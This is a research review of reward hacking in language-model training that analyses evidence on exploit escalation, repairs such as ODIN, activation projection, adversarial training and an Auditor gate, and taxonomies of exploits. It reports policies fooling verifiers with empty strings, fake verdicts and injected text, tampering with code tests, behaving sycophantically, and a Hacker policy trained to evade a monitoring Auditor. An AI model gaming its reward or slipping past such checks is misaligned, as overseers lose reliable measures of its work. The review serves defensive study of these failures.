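The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* claims that exploits escalate as policies grow more capable. Policies first exploit surface features such as length, then produce reasoning that looks sound but isn't. They then learn to manipulate the judge, and finally they tamper with the environment, for example by rewriting the tests that grade their code.

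The survey assembles this sequence from separate studies, and much of the evidence for the later levels does not involve a policy exploiting a learned judge.

| Level | Typical evidence in the survey | Did a policy learn to exploit a learned judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Policies that write longer answers to please a reward model | Yes |
| Reasoning | Tests of whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer | Mostly not |
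| Judge | Prompt injections, or hidden instructions, that researchers designed | No |
| Environment | Coding and agent tasks in which models tamper with tests or reward files | Mostly not |

The survey acknowledges that the attacks on LLM judges do not show a policy modeling its evaluator. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence of such modeling, because their policies learned to inject misleading text through ordinary training.

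Two results don't fit the survey's explanation that policies reach the judge's blind spots as their abilities exceed the judge's. An 8-billion-parameter policy fooled gpt-oss-120b, and a policy trained by Zhao and colleagues fooled a judge ten times its size early in the run, without first working through subtler exploits. Judges can therefore be easy to manipulate even for a weak policy.

To tamper with its environment, a policy needs access as well as ability. If it can only write an answer, it can't rewrite the tests, however capable it is. The survey also describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models trained on tasks that allowed easier forms of gaming were more likely to tamper with their reward later. This supports the idea that gaming can escalate, but the escalation came from training on exploitable tasks, not from greater general ability.

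Few studies directly compare policies. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models. The larger policy started from a higher gold-standard score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold standard was nearly identical. Because it covers only two sizes, the comparison is thin evidence that capability doesn't affect the amount of overoptimization, and it doesn't address whether capability affects the kind of exploit.

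The 2024 study of DPO and similar methods found that smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length, which fits the early part of the survey's sequence. But the survey also cites a test of twelve models by Pandey and colleagues in which larger models were more sycophantic, so a surface-level behavior grew stronger with size instead of being replaced by a more sophisticated one.

A proper test of the effect of capability would vary only the policy's capability, keep the judge, prompts and training method fixed, and record which exploits appear. Liu and colleagues came closest by training three policies against the same judges. The two Qwen policies were less successful than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, which the researchers attributed to differences between the starting models. Those models differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the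 effect of capability.

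## Whether repairing one exploit protects against others

Blocking one exploit may only lead to another. When Lyu and colleagues masked a policy's first exploit, a different one rose sharply only 10 to 20 steps later than the first had. Removing the cause of an exploit should work better, because it should also weaken other exploits with the same cause. Researchers can test for a shared cause by repairing a judge against one exploit and then measuring its vulnerability to another that the repair did not target.

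This test needs a control because a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, reduces many kinds of exploits whatever their causes. If an exploit that the repair didn't target becomes less common, that suggests a shared cause only if the drop is larger than a general restraint like a KL penalty would produce.

### Removing length from the reward

Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced ODIN in 2024 to remove length bias. Their reward model has two outputs that share one underlying language model. Training pushes one output to correlate with answer length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and also pushes their sum to predict which answer annotators preferred. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other.

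This design does not target sycophancy. If annotators preferred the more agreeable of two equally long answers, the remaining output can still learn that preference.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ODIN with other repairs on three tasks. The sycophancy task measures how often the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and a second task measures the length of its answers. In the third, a coding task, the policy can cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B trained with PPO. The helpfulness score comes from the sycophancy task.

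| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO without protection | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |

ODIN undid 75% of the increase in length (compared with 40% for the KL penalty), 57% of the increase in sycophancy (compared with 41%) and 35% of the increase in code gaming (compared with 25%). If ODIN's discarded output tracked only length in all three tasks, its advantage over the KL penalty on sycophancy and code gaming could be because repairing the length exploit also protected against the other two.

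The ensemble's results make that explanation less convincing. The ensemble averages the scores of several independently trained reward models and targets no particular bias, yet it undid 53% of the increase in sycophancy and 31% of the increase in code gaming, almost as much as ODIN did. The policy trained with ODIN was also 12 points less helpful than the one trained without protection, so part of the fall in sycophancy may have occurred because the policy learned less overall.

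Averaging an ensemble's scores cancels errors that only one reward model makes, but not errors that all the models learned from the same preference data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Similarly, all three LLM judges in Zhou's experiment often accepted the same wrong answers.

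### Biases that yield to a linear correction

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model after training, by editing its internal activations. Before the reward model computes a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. To find the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that encodes length, the researchers average it over verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction $\mathbf{p}$, which they remove from every new answer:

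$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{p}$. This is called null-space projection. It requires access to the model's activations but no retraining, and it can remove several directions at once.

The formula also implies when one correction would help with another bias. Suppose the score is a weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}$, and confident wording moves $\mathbf{h}$ along a direction $\mathbf{q}$, which earns a bonus of $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{q}$. After the length direction is gone, the bonus becomes

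$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{q} - (\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{q})(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p})$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, $\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{q}$ is zero and the bonus for confidence stays the same. Otherwise, the bonus changes and can either grow or shrink.

Fein and colleagues built a separate direction for each bias and tested it mainly on that bias. Their results therefore show which biases this method can correct, but not whether correcting length reduces overconfidence. The table shows, before and after the matching correction, how many percentage points accuracy changes when the correct solution is verbose instead of concise, and how many it drops when the correct answer expresses doubt. Both would ideally be near zero.

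| Reward model | Change from verbose wording | Loss from hedging |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

The method corrected a preference for long answers in DeBERTa and the opposite preference in the newer models. It was less reliable at correcting bias from the order of options. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 28 points to 4, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 8.

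The correction worked poorly for sycophancy. On BigBench, removing the agreement direction cut the share of wrong suggestions that Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, the rate at which correct suggestions helped it also fell, from 57% to 17%. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted more wrong suggestions than before (89%, up from 76%), and correct ones helped it less often (28%, down from 96%).

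Fein and colleagues therefore divide biases into low-complexity ones (length, hedging and order), which a linear correction can reduce, and high-complexity ones (sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models), which are hard to reduce this way. To test this division another way, they trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what was left. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

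In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC for detecting length fell from 0.996 with the first classifier to 0.509 with the second, so one direction held almost all the information about length. In the smallest Skywork model, however, the second classifier could still detect length with an AUC of 0.77. Sycophancy was hard to detect even with the first classifier, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77.

The division describes how reward models represent these biases, not how they acquired them. Linear correction could work on both length and hedging biases even if the two came from unrelated patterns in the training data.

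#### Side effects of the correction

The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues count a loss of under five points as acceptable, which is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

Correcting one kind of length bias can strengthen another. The newer reward models penalize artificially inflated solutions but tend to favor longer answers on varied prompts. Removing the penalty from AllenAI-Llama-8B raised the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. DeBERTa had only the older bias toward longer answers, and correcting it lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

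The researchers also tested the length correction with best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts. They computed a new length direction from AlpacaEval answers because one from mathematics solutions may not suit other tasks. The average absolute correlation between score and length within each set of answers fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Answer quality, measured by length-adjusted win rate, improved with four of the five reward models and got worse with AllenAI-Llama-8B.

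The hedging correction also had a drawback. On MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, it had almost always scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one. After the correction it did so only 65% of the time, so unnecessary hedging now often earns a higher score. On questions it got wrong, the figure fell from 99% to 34%. The correction weakened the model's preference for directness but made it depend much more on whether the model knows the answer.

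Removing too much can destroy useful information. In the test with low, medium and high confidence labels, setting α = 1 raised the correlation between the preferred label and the model's own success from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At α = 1.5, the correlation was about zero for both.

HARVE and BiasReducer, two repairs from 2026, are meant to remove several biases at once. Reducing many biases shows transfer only if the repair used no examples of some of them. Researchers could test for this with RewardHackBench, which Liu, Bo and colleagues built to evaluate HARVE. For example, they could repair a reward model using only the pairs with fake authority and then measure its accuracy on the pairs with missing caveats.

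### Training a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues trained a verifier called Master-RM to reject near-empty answers, and kept their test strings out of the training data. They started with 160,000 examples from earlier work, each containing a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labeled it NO. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples.

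Master-RM accepted the ten short strings 0.1% of the time on average across the five benchmarks. The highest rate for any string on any benchmark was 2.9%. A verifier fine-tuned from the same model on only the original 160,000 examples accepted them 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% at worst.

Qwen2.5-7B itself accepted the strings 12.6% of the time on average, so most of the improvement came before the researchers added any first sentences to the training data. Some of the improvement may come from the different prompt that the fine-tuned verifiers use. The original labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts the same strings 67% of the time. Its verdicts on real attempts were apparently still good enough to teach a smaller model to reject most empty ones.

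The added examples mattered mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the earlier verifier still made many errors. The table shows the five strings it accepted most often there.

| Response | Without the added first sentences | Master-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 11.5% | 0.1% |
| Colon | 11.0% | 2.9% |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| "Solution" | 6.0% | 1.0% |

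Some of the strings are more similar to the added training data than others. One training sentence that Zhao and colleagues published only announces a plan to find two sets and then their intersection. "Let's solve this problem step by step." is very similar, except that it doesn't mention the content of the question. A blank space or a colon shares no words with the training sentences, so the improvement on those strings is a harder test of generalization.

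Even so, all ten strings lack an answer, as the training sentences almost always do. Master-RM could have learned only to reject responses without an answer, which would be enough to reject all ten. That rule would not catch a wrong number at the end of a plausible solution, and it might not catch a fake verdict such as "Final Decision: Yes", which looks like a conclusion. Master-RM is therefore good evidence that a repair can transfer from some responses without an answer to others, but these strings don't test whether it transfers to other kinds of exploit.

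Zhao and colleagues found no loss of ordinary accuracy. Both verifiers agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of 2,500 responses from Qwen2.5-7B. However, GPT-4o itself accepts some of the strings, so this comparison is weak evidence about answers that GPT-4o wrongly accepts.

### Changing how the judge gives its verdict

Huang and colleagues tried a change that targets no particular string. Their policy had exploited a generative verifier, which wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. They replaced it with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, a discriminative verifier that outputs only the verdict. Like the earlier verifier, xVerify received only the answers that a rule-based program had rejected.

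The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o gold standard at all seven reported checkpoints. At step 550, the training reward was 0.5555 and GPT-4o's was 0.5527. With the generative verifier, the two rewards had separated at about step 450. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550, the highest value in the run.

xVerify also accepted no more than 1.1% of any of the 13 kinds of strings that the researchers wrote, including both empty answers and fake instructions. This is broader protection than the tests of Master-RM demonstrate. But the discriminative format may not be what protects it, since its training and size differ too.

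The training run is also weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. In the same set-up, the policy did not exploit DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B either, even though that generative judge accepted 12% of the strings.

Removing the written reasoning does not protect judges in general. The policies that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained on open-ended tasks hacked every judge that gave a score without writing out its reasoning first.

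### Searching for new failures during repair

The repairs described so far start from a list of known weaknesses. Adversarial training instead uses a second policy to find new ones, adds examples of them to the training data, and repeats the search on the repaired reward model.

In the method of Bukharin and colleagues, called Adv-RM, the adversary looks for answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. Let $R_1$ be the score from the model under attack, $R_2$ the score from the other model, and $T$ the average score that $R_1$ gives ordinary answers to the prompt. The adversary's reward is

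$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where λ is typically greater than 1 and $C$ is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. An answer that both models like earns little, so the adversary moves toward answers that fool only the first.

The researchers tested the search on reward models trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter gold standard. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the answer above average and the gold standard scored it far below average. With four attempts per prompt, the search succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while a policy trained three times too long against the reward model succeeded on 1.3%. The search also succeeded over 80% of the time against leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to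 answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above an adversarial one, and trained a new model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and added the failures they found to the data. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

Policies could train against the repaired models for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. Ordinary policies rarely produce the adversary's strange answers, so the result suggests the repair also protected against exploits the adversary was not designed to find.

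Exploits can remain after attacks stop succeeding. Adv-RM's search needs two reward models that disagree, and models trained on the same preferences often share biases. Beigi and colleagues give this explanation for Adv-RM's results in their comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B, Adv-RM left sycophancy at 47.6% and code gaming at 36.4%, only slightly below ODIN's figures, though its helpfulness score was 5.6 points higher.

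#### An auditor that watches the reward model

Beigi and colleagues' own method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a detector. A policy called the Hacker learns to earn high scores, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognize its exploits from the reward model's activations. The Hacker also earns reward for evading the Auditor, so each has to adapt to the other. The Auditor outputs a probability $A$ that an answer is genuine, and ordinary training then uses the reward

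$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

Among answers that the reward model scored similarly high, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one at 0.21 keeps 4%.

This reduced sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B to 36.4%, close to the starting level of 34.1%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Code gaming fell to 18.4% but remained well above the starting 3.8%. When the researchers instead used the Hacker's answers to retrain the reward model, sycophancy was 43.1% and code gaming was 32.3%. They conclude that a policy can eventually get around a one-time repair.

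The researchers also trained Auditors on one task and used them on the others, the most direct test of transfer among these repairs.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

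Beigi and colleagues describe transfer involving code gaming as weaker but still meaningful. A comparison with the KL penalty alone casts doubt on whether it is meaningful. The starting levels in this experiment match those of Llama-2-7B, for which a KL penalty alone gave 57.6% sycophancy, 271 tokens and 47.9% code gaming. The Auditors trained on sycophancy and length reduced code gaming no more than the penalty alone did, and their runs also included a KL penalty. The Auditor trained on code gaming did only slightly better than the penalty alone on the other two tasks.

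Transfer between sycophancy and length is much larger than the penalty can explain. The two exploits may have a common cause in the reward model. Alternatively, if the Hacker's sycophantic answers were also long, the Auditor could have learned to detect length from them. It could also have learned to recognize answers that differ from those in the preference data, since its genuine examples all came from there. Matching the sycophantic and genuine answers for length would help separate these explanations.

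Learning to exploit one task can make a policy exploit another, even where the defense doesn't transfer. A Hacker trained only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and one trained on sycophancy raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. A policy may therefore acquire a general tendency to exploit its reward, even though the resulting answers show up differently in the reward model.

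The researchers also stored up to 1,000 of the Hacker's earlier answers that had been hard to detect and mixed them into the Auditor's later training. Lowering the limit to 250 raised code gaming after the repair from 18.4% to 25.0% and sycophancy from 36.4% to 40.7%. Learning to detect the Hacker's current exploits apparently did not fully protect against its earlier ones.

The Auditor is fixed once ordinary training begins. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain reliable because the Hacker attacked it more aggressively than an ordinary policy would. But the Auditor is also a learned judge, so training against the gated reward for long enough pushes the policy to fool the Auditor too.

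## How many families the known exploits form

Researchers can group exploits by whether the same repair works against them, by what the answers look like, or by what goes wrong in the judge. These criteria often produce different groupings, so the number of families depends on which criterion researchers use.

### One exploit under three criteria

Suppose a policy answers a mathematics question with only the sentence "The answer is correct."

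If exploits are grouped by surface form, this response belongs with other short claims of success, such as the single word "True", and a lone "{" belongs in a different family. Lyu and colleagues sorted answers this way when they wrote rules to detect their 14 patterns. A program can apply such rules, but somebody has to decide how finely to divide the forms. For example, "True" and "The answer is correct" could be one family or two.

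If exploits are grouped by cause, the same response could belong to any of three families. If the judge overlooks the response and compares its own solution to the reference, the claim works for the same reason a blank space does. If the judge instead copies the claim into its own reasoning, the response belongs with the fake verdict "Final Decision: Yes". Or the judge may have learned that assertive answers are usually right, in which case the response belongs with confidently worded wrong answers. The cause may also differ between judges.

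If exploits are grouped by the repair that stops them, this sentence's family depends on which repair developers choose. A rule that rejects only this sentence puts it in its own family, while training a judge to reject near-empty answers might group it with openers and blank spaces.

Repairing a reward model against some faults can do little for others. With HARVE, Liu and colleagues edited the scoring weights of eight reward models to remove directions linked to the three or four kinds of fault in professional answers that each model handled worst. Accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points on those faults, but by only about one point on the rest of RewardHackBench. The models had been getting about 20% of the remaining pairs wrong, so there was room for a larger gain.

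A category that looks sensible can also combine exploits that judges handle very differently. RewardHackBench includes two kinds of broken reasoning. Six of the eight reward models preferred the sound answer in every test pair of one kind, but they did so in only 57% to 79% of pairs of the other.

### Four published lists

Researchers have made their lists for different purposes. The 14 patterns are responses with no real work, whereas RewardHackBench contains complete but faulty answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits into its four levels by what they target. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find six features that a reward model appears to overrate.

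The table below matches these lists by content. A dash means that a list has no clear counterpart.

| Kind of exploit | Lyu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | – | – | Surface features | Verbosity padding, scope broadening |
| Formatting or polished style | – | Style over substance | Surface features | Polished prestige style |
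| Agreement with the user | – | Sycophantic | Surface features | Contextual mirroring |
| Confident wording or missing caveats | – | Sycophantic | – | Assertive decisiveness |
| Precise-sounding uncertainty | – | – | – | Quantified uncertainty |
| Unsupported authority | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | Surface-form mimicry | – | – |
| Unsound or missing reasoning | Proof announced but not given | Broken reasoning | Reasoning | – |
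| Answer to a different question | – | Off-topic | – | – |
| No content | Symbols, random characters, openers | – | Judge | – |
| Instructions or verdicts aimed at the judge | Fake system notices, fake verdicts | – | Judge | – |
| Tampering with tests or logs | – | – | Environment | – |

No kind of exploit appears in all four lists. Style, agreement and bad reasoning each appear in three. Precise-sounding uncertainty, answers to a different question, and tampering each appear in only one.

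Some of these matches are debatable. Contextual mirroring means restating the user's details or feelings, which a policy can do without agreeing with the user. Empty answers fit the survey's broad category of blind spots in the judge, though the survey does not list them by name.

Many of the gaps come from how researchers built the lists. Liu et al. kept their professional answers nearly equal in length, which ruled out length as an exploit there. He et al. compared ordinary answers, where a lone "{" is unlikely to appear. The 11 rows are therefore a poor estimate of how many separate weaknesses judges have.

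### Asking why a reward model prefers an answer

An automated search can test whether the list of known exploits is nearly complete, because it might find exploits that nobody thought to look for. He et al. trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. Each explanation names a single feature, such as a step-by-step layout. A second language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

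In one example, two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 are both wrong (the solution is v = −1). One works through several steps to v = 24 and scores 4.8, while the other only states v = 4 and scores 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first answer lowers its score by 3.6 points.

The test is lenient because it counts any change in the right direction, however small. A feature with no real effect would still pass both parts a quarter of the time if each edit moved the score up or down at random. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, 43% to 45% of the trained models' explanations passed.

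To look for biases, He and colleagues used 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both parts and the human preference label favored the other answer. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the explanations, leaving six mechanisms. The researchers illustrate each by editing the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Mechanism | Edit to the sentence | Closest earlier finding |
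|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the figure in other words | Preference for long answers |
| Polished prestige style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" | Polished but flawed answers |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the figures the user gave | Overlap with the question, measured by Shinoda and colleagues |
| Scope broadening | Mentions precision and recall as well | Broad answers that gain rubric credit |
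| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" | Preference for answers without hedging |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" | No close match |

Quantified uncertainty is the only one that looks clearly new. It contrasts with the results of Fein and colleagues, who found that reward models usually gave lower scores to answers that admitted doubt. Reward models might favor numerical ranges because they seem precise and mark down vague hedges because they seem weak. But the two studies tested different reward models, so checking this would require testing both kinds of phrasing on the same models.

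He and colleagues gave the explainer hints, though they did not restrict its explanations to a fixed list. GPT-4o wrote the explainer's first training examples from a prompt that named length, redundancy, formatting, structure, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts. About a fifth of the training pairs came from datasets of known reward hacks. The search found padding, prestige language and confidence, which is unsurprising given this training.

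#### Testing the discoveries on other benchmarks

He and colleagues also used the discovered biases to repair reward models. They rewrote the worse answer in a pair to include one of the biases, kept the better answer as the preferred one, and fine-tuned the models on a mixture of such pairs and ordinary ones. They fine-tuned a control model on the same number of pairs, all ordinary.

They tested the results on RewardHackBench and on JudgeBiasBench, another benchmark for biases in judges. The table shows the average scores in percent.

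| Reward model | JudgeBiasBench: before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs | RewardHackBench: before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (1.7B) | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

On JudgeBiasBench, FsfairX and RM-Mistral gained four to five points more from the targeted pairs than from ordinary pairs. This suggests that the discovered biases overlap with those in the benchmark. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs produced most of the improvement, so the overall gain is weaker evidence of a shared family. Skywork improved little on either benchmark. Its remaining weaknesses may differ from the ones the search found or be harder to train away.

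### Searching the preference labels

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for patterns in labeled text instead of starting from a judge's scores. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether an answer has more than 300 words. A statistical test keeps the patterns associated with a label and checks them again on separate data.

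They applied this search to RewardBench 2, the benchmark of preferred and rejected answers that Fein and colleagues also used. In the table, an odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of the label shown are twice as high for answers with the pattern as for answers without it.

| Subset | Patterns that passed | Example | Label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
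| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Answer much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | – | – | – |

The search found length, formatting and refusal patterns without instructions to look for them. Ravuru and Srivastava describe this as recovering known reward-model biases, but they did not test a reward model on this benchmark. In the Focus subset, long answers and lists usually belong to the rejected answer, so a reward model that favored them would lose points. Refusing can be the right response to an unsafe request, so the association with apologies in the Safety subset may be partly legitimate.

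The missing test matters because a pattern can predict the label without the model using it, as their other experiments show. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" strongly predicted the label, but removing them hardly changed the predictions of BERT, an older language model used as a classifier. None of the 13 patterns tested on the reviews passed the check for whether the model actually used them. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, also failed this check with both classifiers.

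The researchers cite no earlier work for the mathematics opener or the section headers, but both are close to known exploits. The opener resembles "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which fooled several LLM judges, and headers are another kind of formatting. Other patterns look like accidents of the dataset. Mismatched parentheses were more common in preferred mathematics answers, and one of the leading patterns in the Ties subset was the names of the *Harry Potter* houses.

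The subsets add up to 426 patterns, but many overlap. For example, "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words" count as separate patterns. Finer thresholds would lengthen the list without revealing anything new about judges.

### Why there might be only a few families

The survey makes the broadest argument that the known exploits form one family. It defines a gap as the true reward minus the judge's reward, and describes length bias, sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning as different ways to exploit it. The gap exists because a judge compresses many qualities into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score.

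This account covers every exploit only because an exploit is by definition an answer that the judge overrates, so we can't use it to count the causes. Compression also allows an open-ended list, since any number of different answers can share a score.

A more testable argument is that judges share training data and learn the same cues. Results on RewardHackBench allow a rough check. FsfairX and RM-Mistral both come from Dong and colleagues but use different base models, Llama 3 and Mistral. Their scores differ by an average of 5 percentage points across the benchmark's 13 kinds of fault. FsfairX differs by 15 points from a Skywork model of the same size that is also built on a Llama model.

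This is only one comparison, but it suggests that training data or methods matter more here than the base model. It supports only part of the argument, because shared data can explain why two judges have the same weaknesses even if each judge has many unrelated ones.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence on whether one cue underlies different faults. They estimated a style direction in each reward model by comparing its internal activations for the longest and shortest quarters of a set of sound answers. The average cosine similarity between this direction and those linked to particular faults was 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

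Removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted faults by 0.8 points on average. If a common preference for style caused most of these faults, removing it should have raised accuracy. The result is evidence against a single cause, although the style direction was based on length, which may be an imperfect measure of style.

Searches keep finding the same biases, which also seems to favor a short list of families, but UNMASK and RewardExplainer aren't independent searches. Their later steps differ, but GPT-4o proposed the patterns in UNMASK and wrote the explainer's first training examples in RewardExplainer. GPT-4o may have learned about length bias and sycophancy from published research.

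### Why the list might stay open

An exploit can take unlimited surface forms, since a policy can always change a word or add a random character. A repair that blocks only exact strings will miss these variants, and a variant may work even better than the original. But thousands of variants could still share one cause and one repair.

New discoveries in leading reward models are stronger evidence that earlier lists were incomplete. Fein and colleagues, for example, measured the effects of option order and of particular language models' style. The older DeBERTa model also showed both biases, so they may not have arisen with newer reward models.

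The penalty for padded answers is harder to classify. It is the opposite of the older preference for long answers, so a list sorted by surface form would count the two separately. But the same correction method reduced both, which suggests that reward models represent them similarly, even if different training data produced them.

Interactions could also add many exploits. Two features $a$ and $b$ interact when the effect of adding both differs from the sum of their separate effects:

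$$I = [r_{ab} - r_0] - [r_a - r_0] - [r_b - r_0]$$

Here $r_0$ is the score with neither feature. Six features give 57 combinations of two or more. Hwang and colleagues found that combining persuasive appeals could have a larger effect than using one, but most probes change only one feature at a time.

Liu and colleagues claim to have found a strong interaction inside reward models. Removing only the style part of the fault directions lowered correct choices by 0.8 points, and removing only the rest raised them by 5.3. Removing the full directions raised them by 16.7 points, far more than the 4.5 points from adding the two separate effects. They conclude that reward hacking arises from features acting jointly.

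The geometry of the edit offers another explanation. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the final scoring weights and $\mathbf{d}$ the difference between the activations of the faulty and the sound answer. Removing a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 lowers the faulty answer's advantage by $(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{v})(\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{d})$. If $\mathbf{v} = a\mathbf{s} + b\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is style and $\mathbf{u}$ is everything else, this equals

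$$a^2(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{s})(\mathbf{s}^\top\mathbf{d}) + b^2(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{u})(\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{d}) + ab\left[(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{s})(\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{d}) + (\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{u})(\mathbf{s}^\top\mathbf{d})\right]$$

The part in square brackets appears only when the full direction is removed, but it would appear even if the two cues contributed to the score independently. The experiment therefore shows that the full edit works better, but it doesn't establish that the cues interact. A more direct test would be to add each feature to the answers themselves, separately and then together.

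### Counting exploits that no detector recognizes

Researchers can count only the exploits that their methods can recognize. Lyu and colleagues' detectors correctly classified all 6,123 labeled examples of known hacking patterns and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. Neither test measures how well the detectors find unknown exploits. The detectors' rules exclude any response with real mathematical work, so they would miss the convincing wrong solutions that Zhou's policies learned to write.

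UNMASK is limited in a different way, because it can only find patterns that can be written as true-or-false tests. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this rules out many shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style. When none of the 95 candidates passed on precise instruction following, they could not tell whether the labels had no surface patterns or had patterns that the search could not express.

An experiment on online comments shows how much the choice of search can matter. The dataset has labels for eight identity groups whose mention can mislead a classifier into marking a comment as toxic. The top ten results from a search for single words were all insults and covered none of the groups, so anyone using only that search might have concluded that insults were the whole problem. UNMASK's top ten covered six of the eight groups, missing *male* and *female*.

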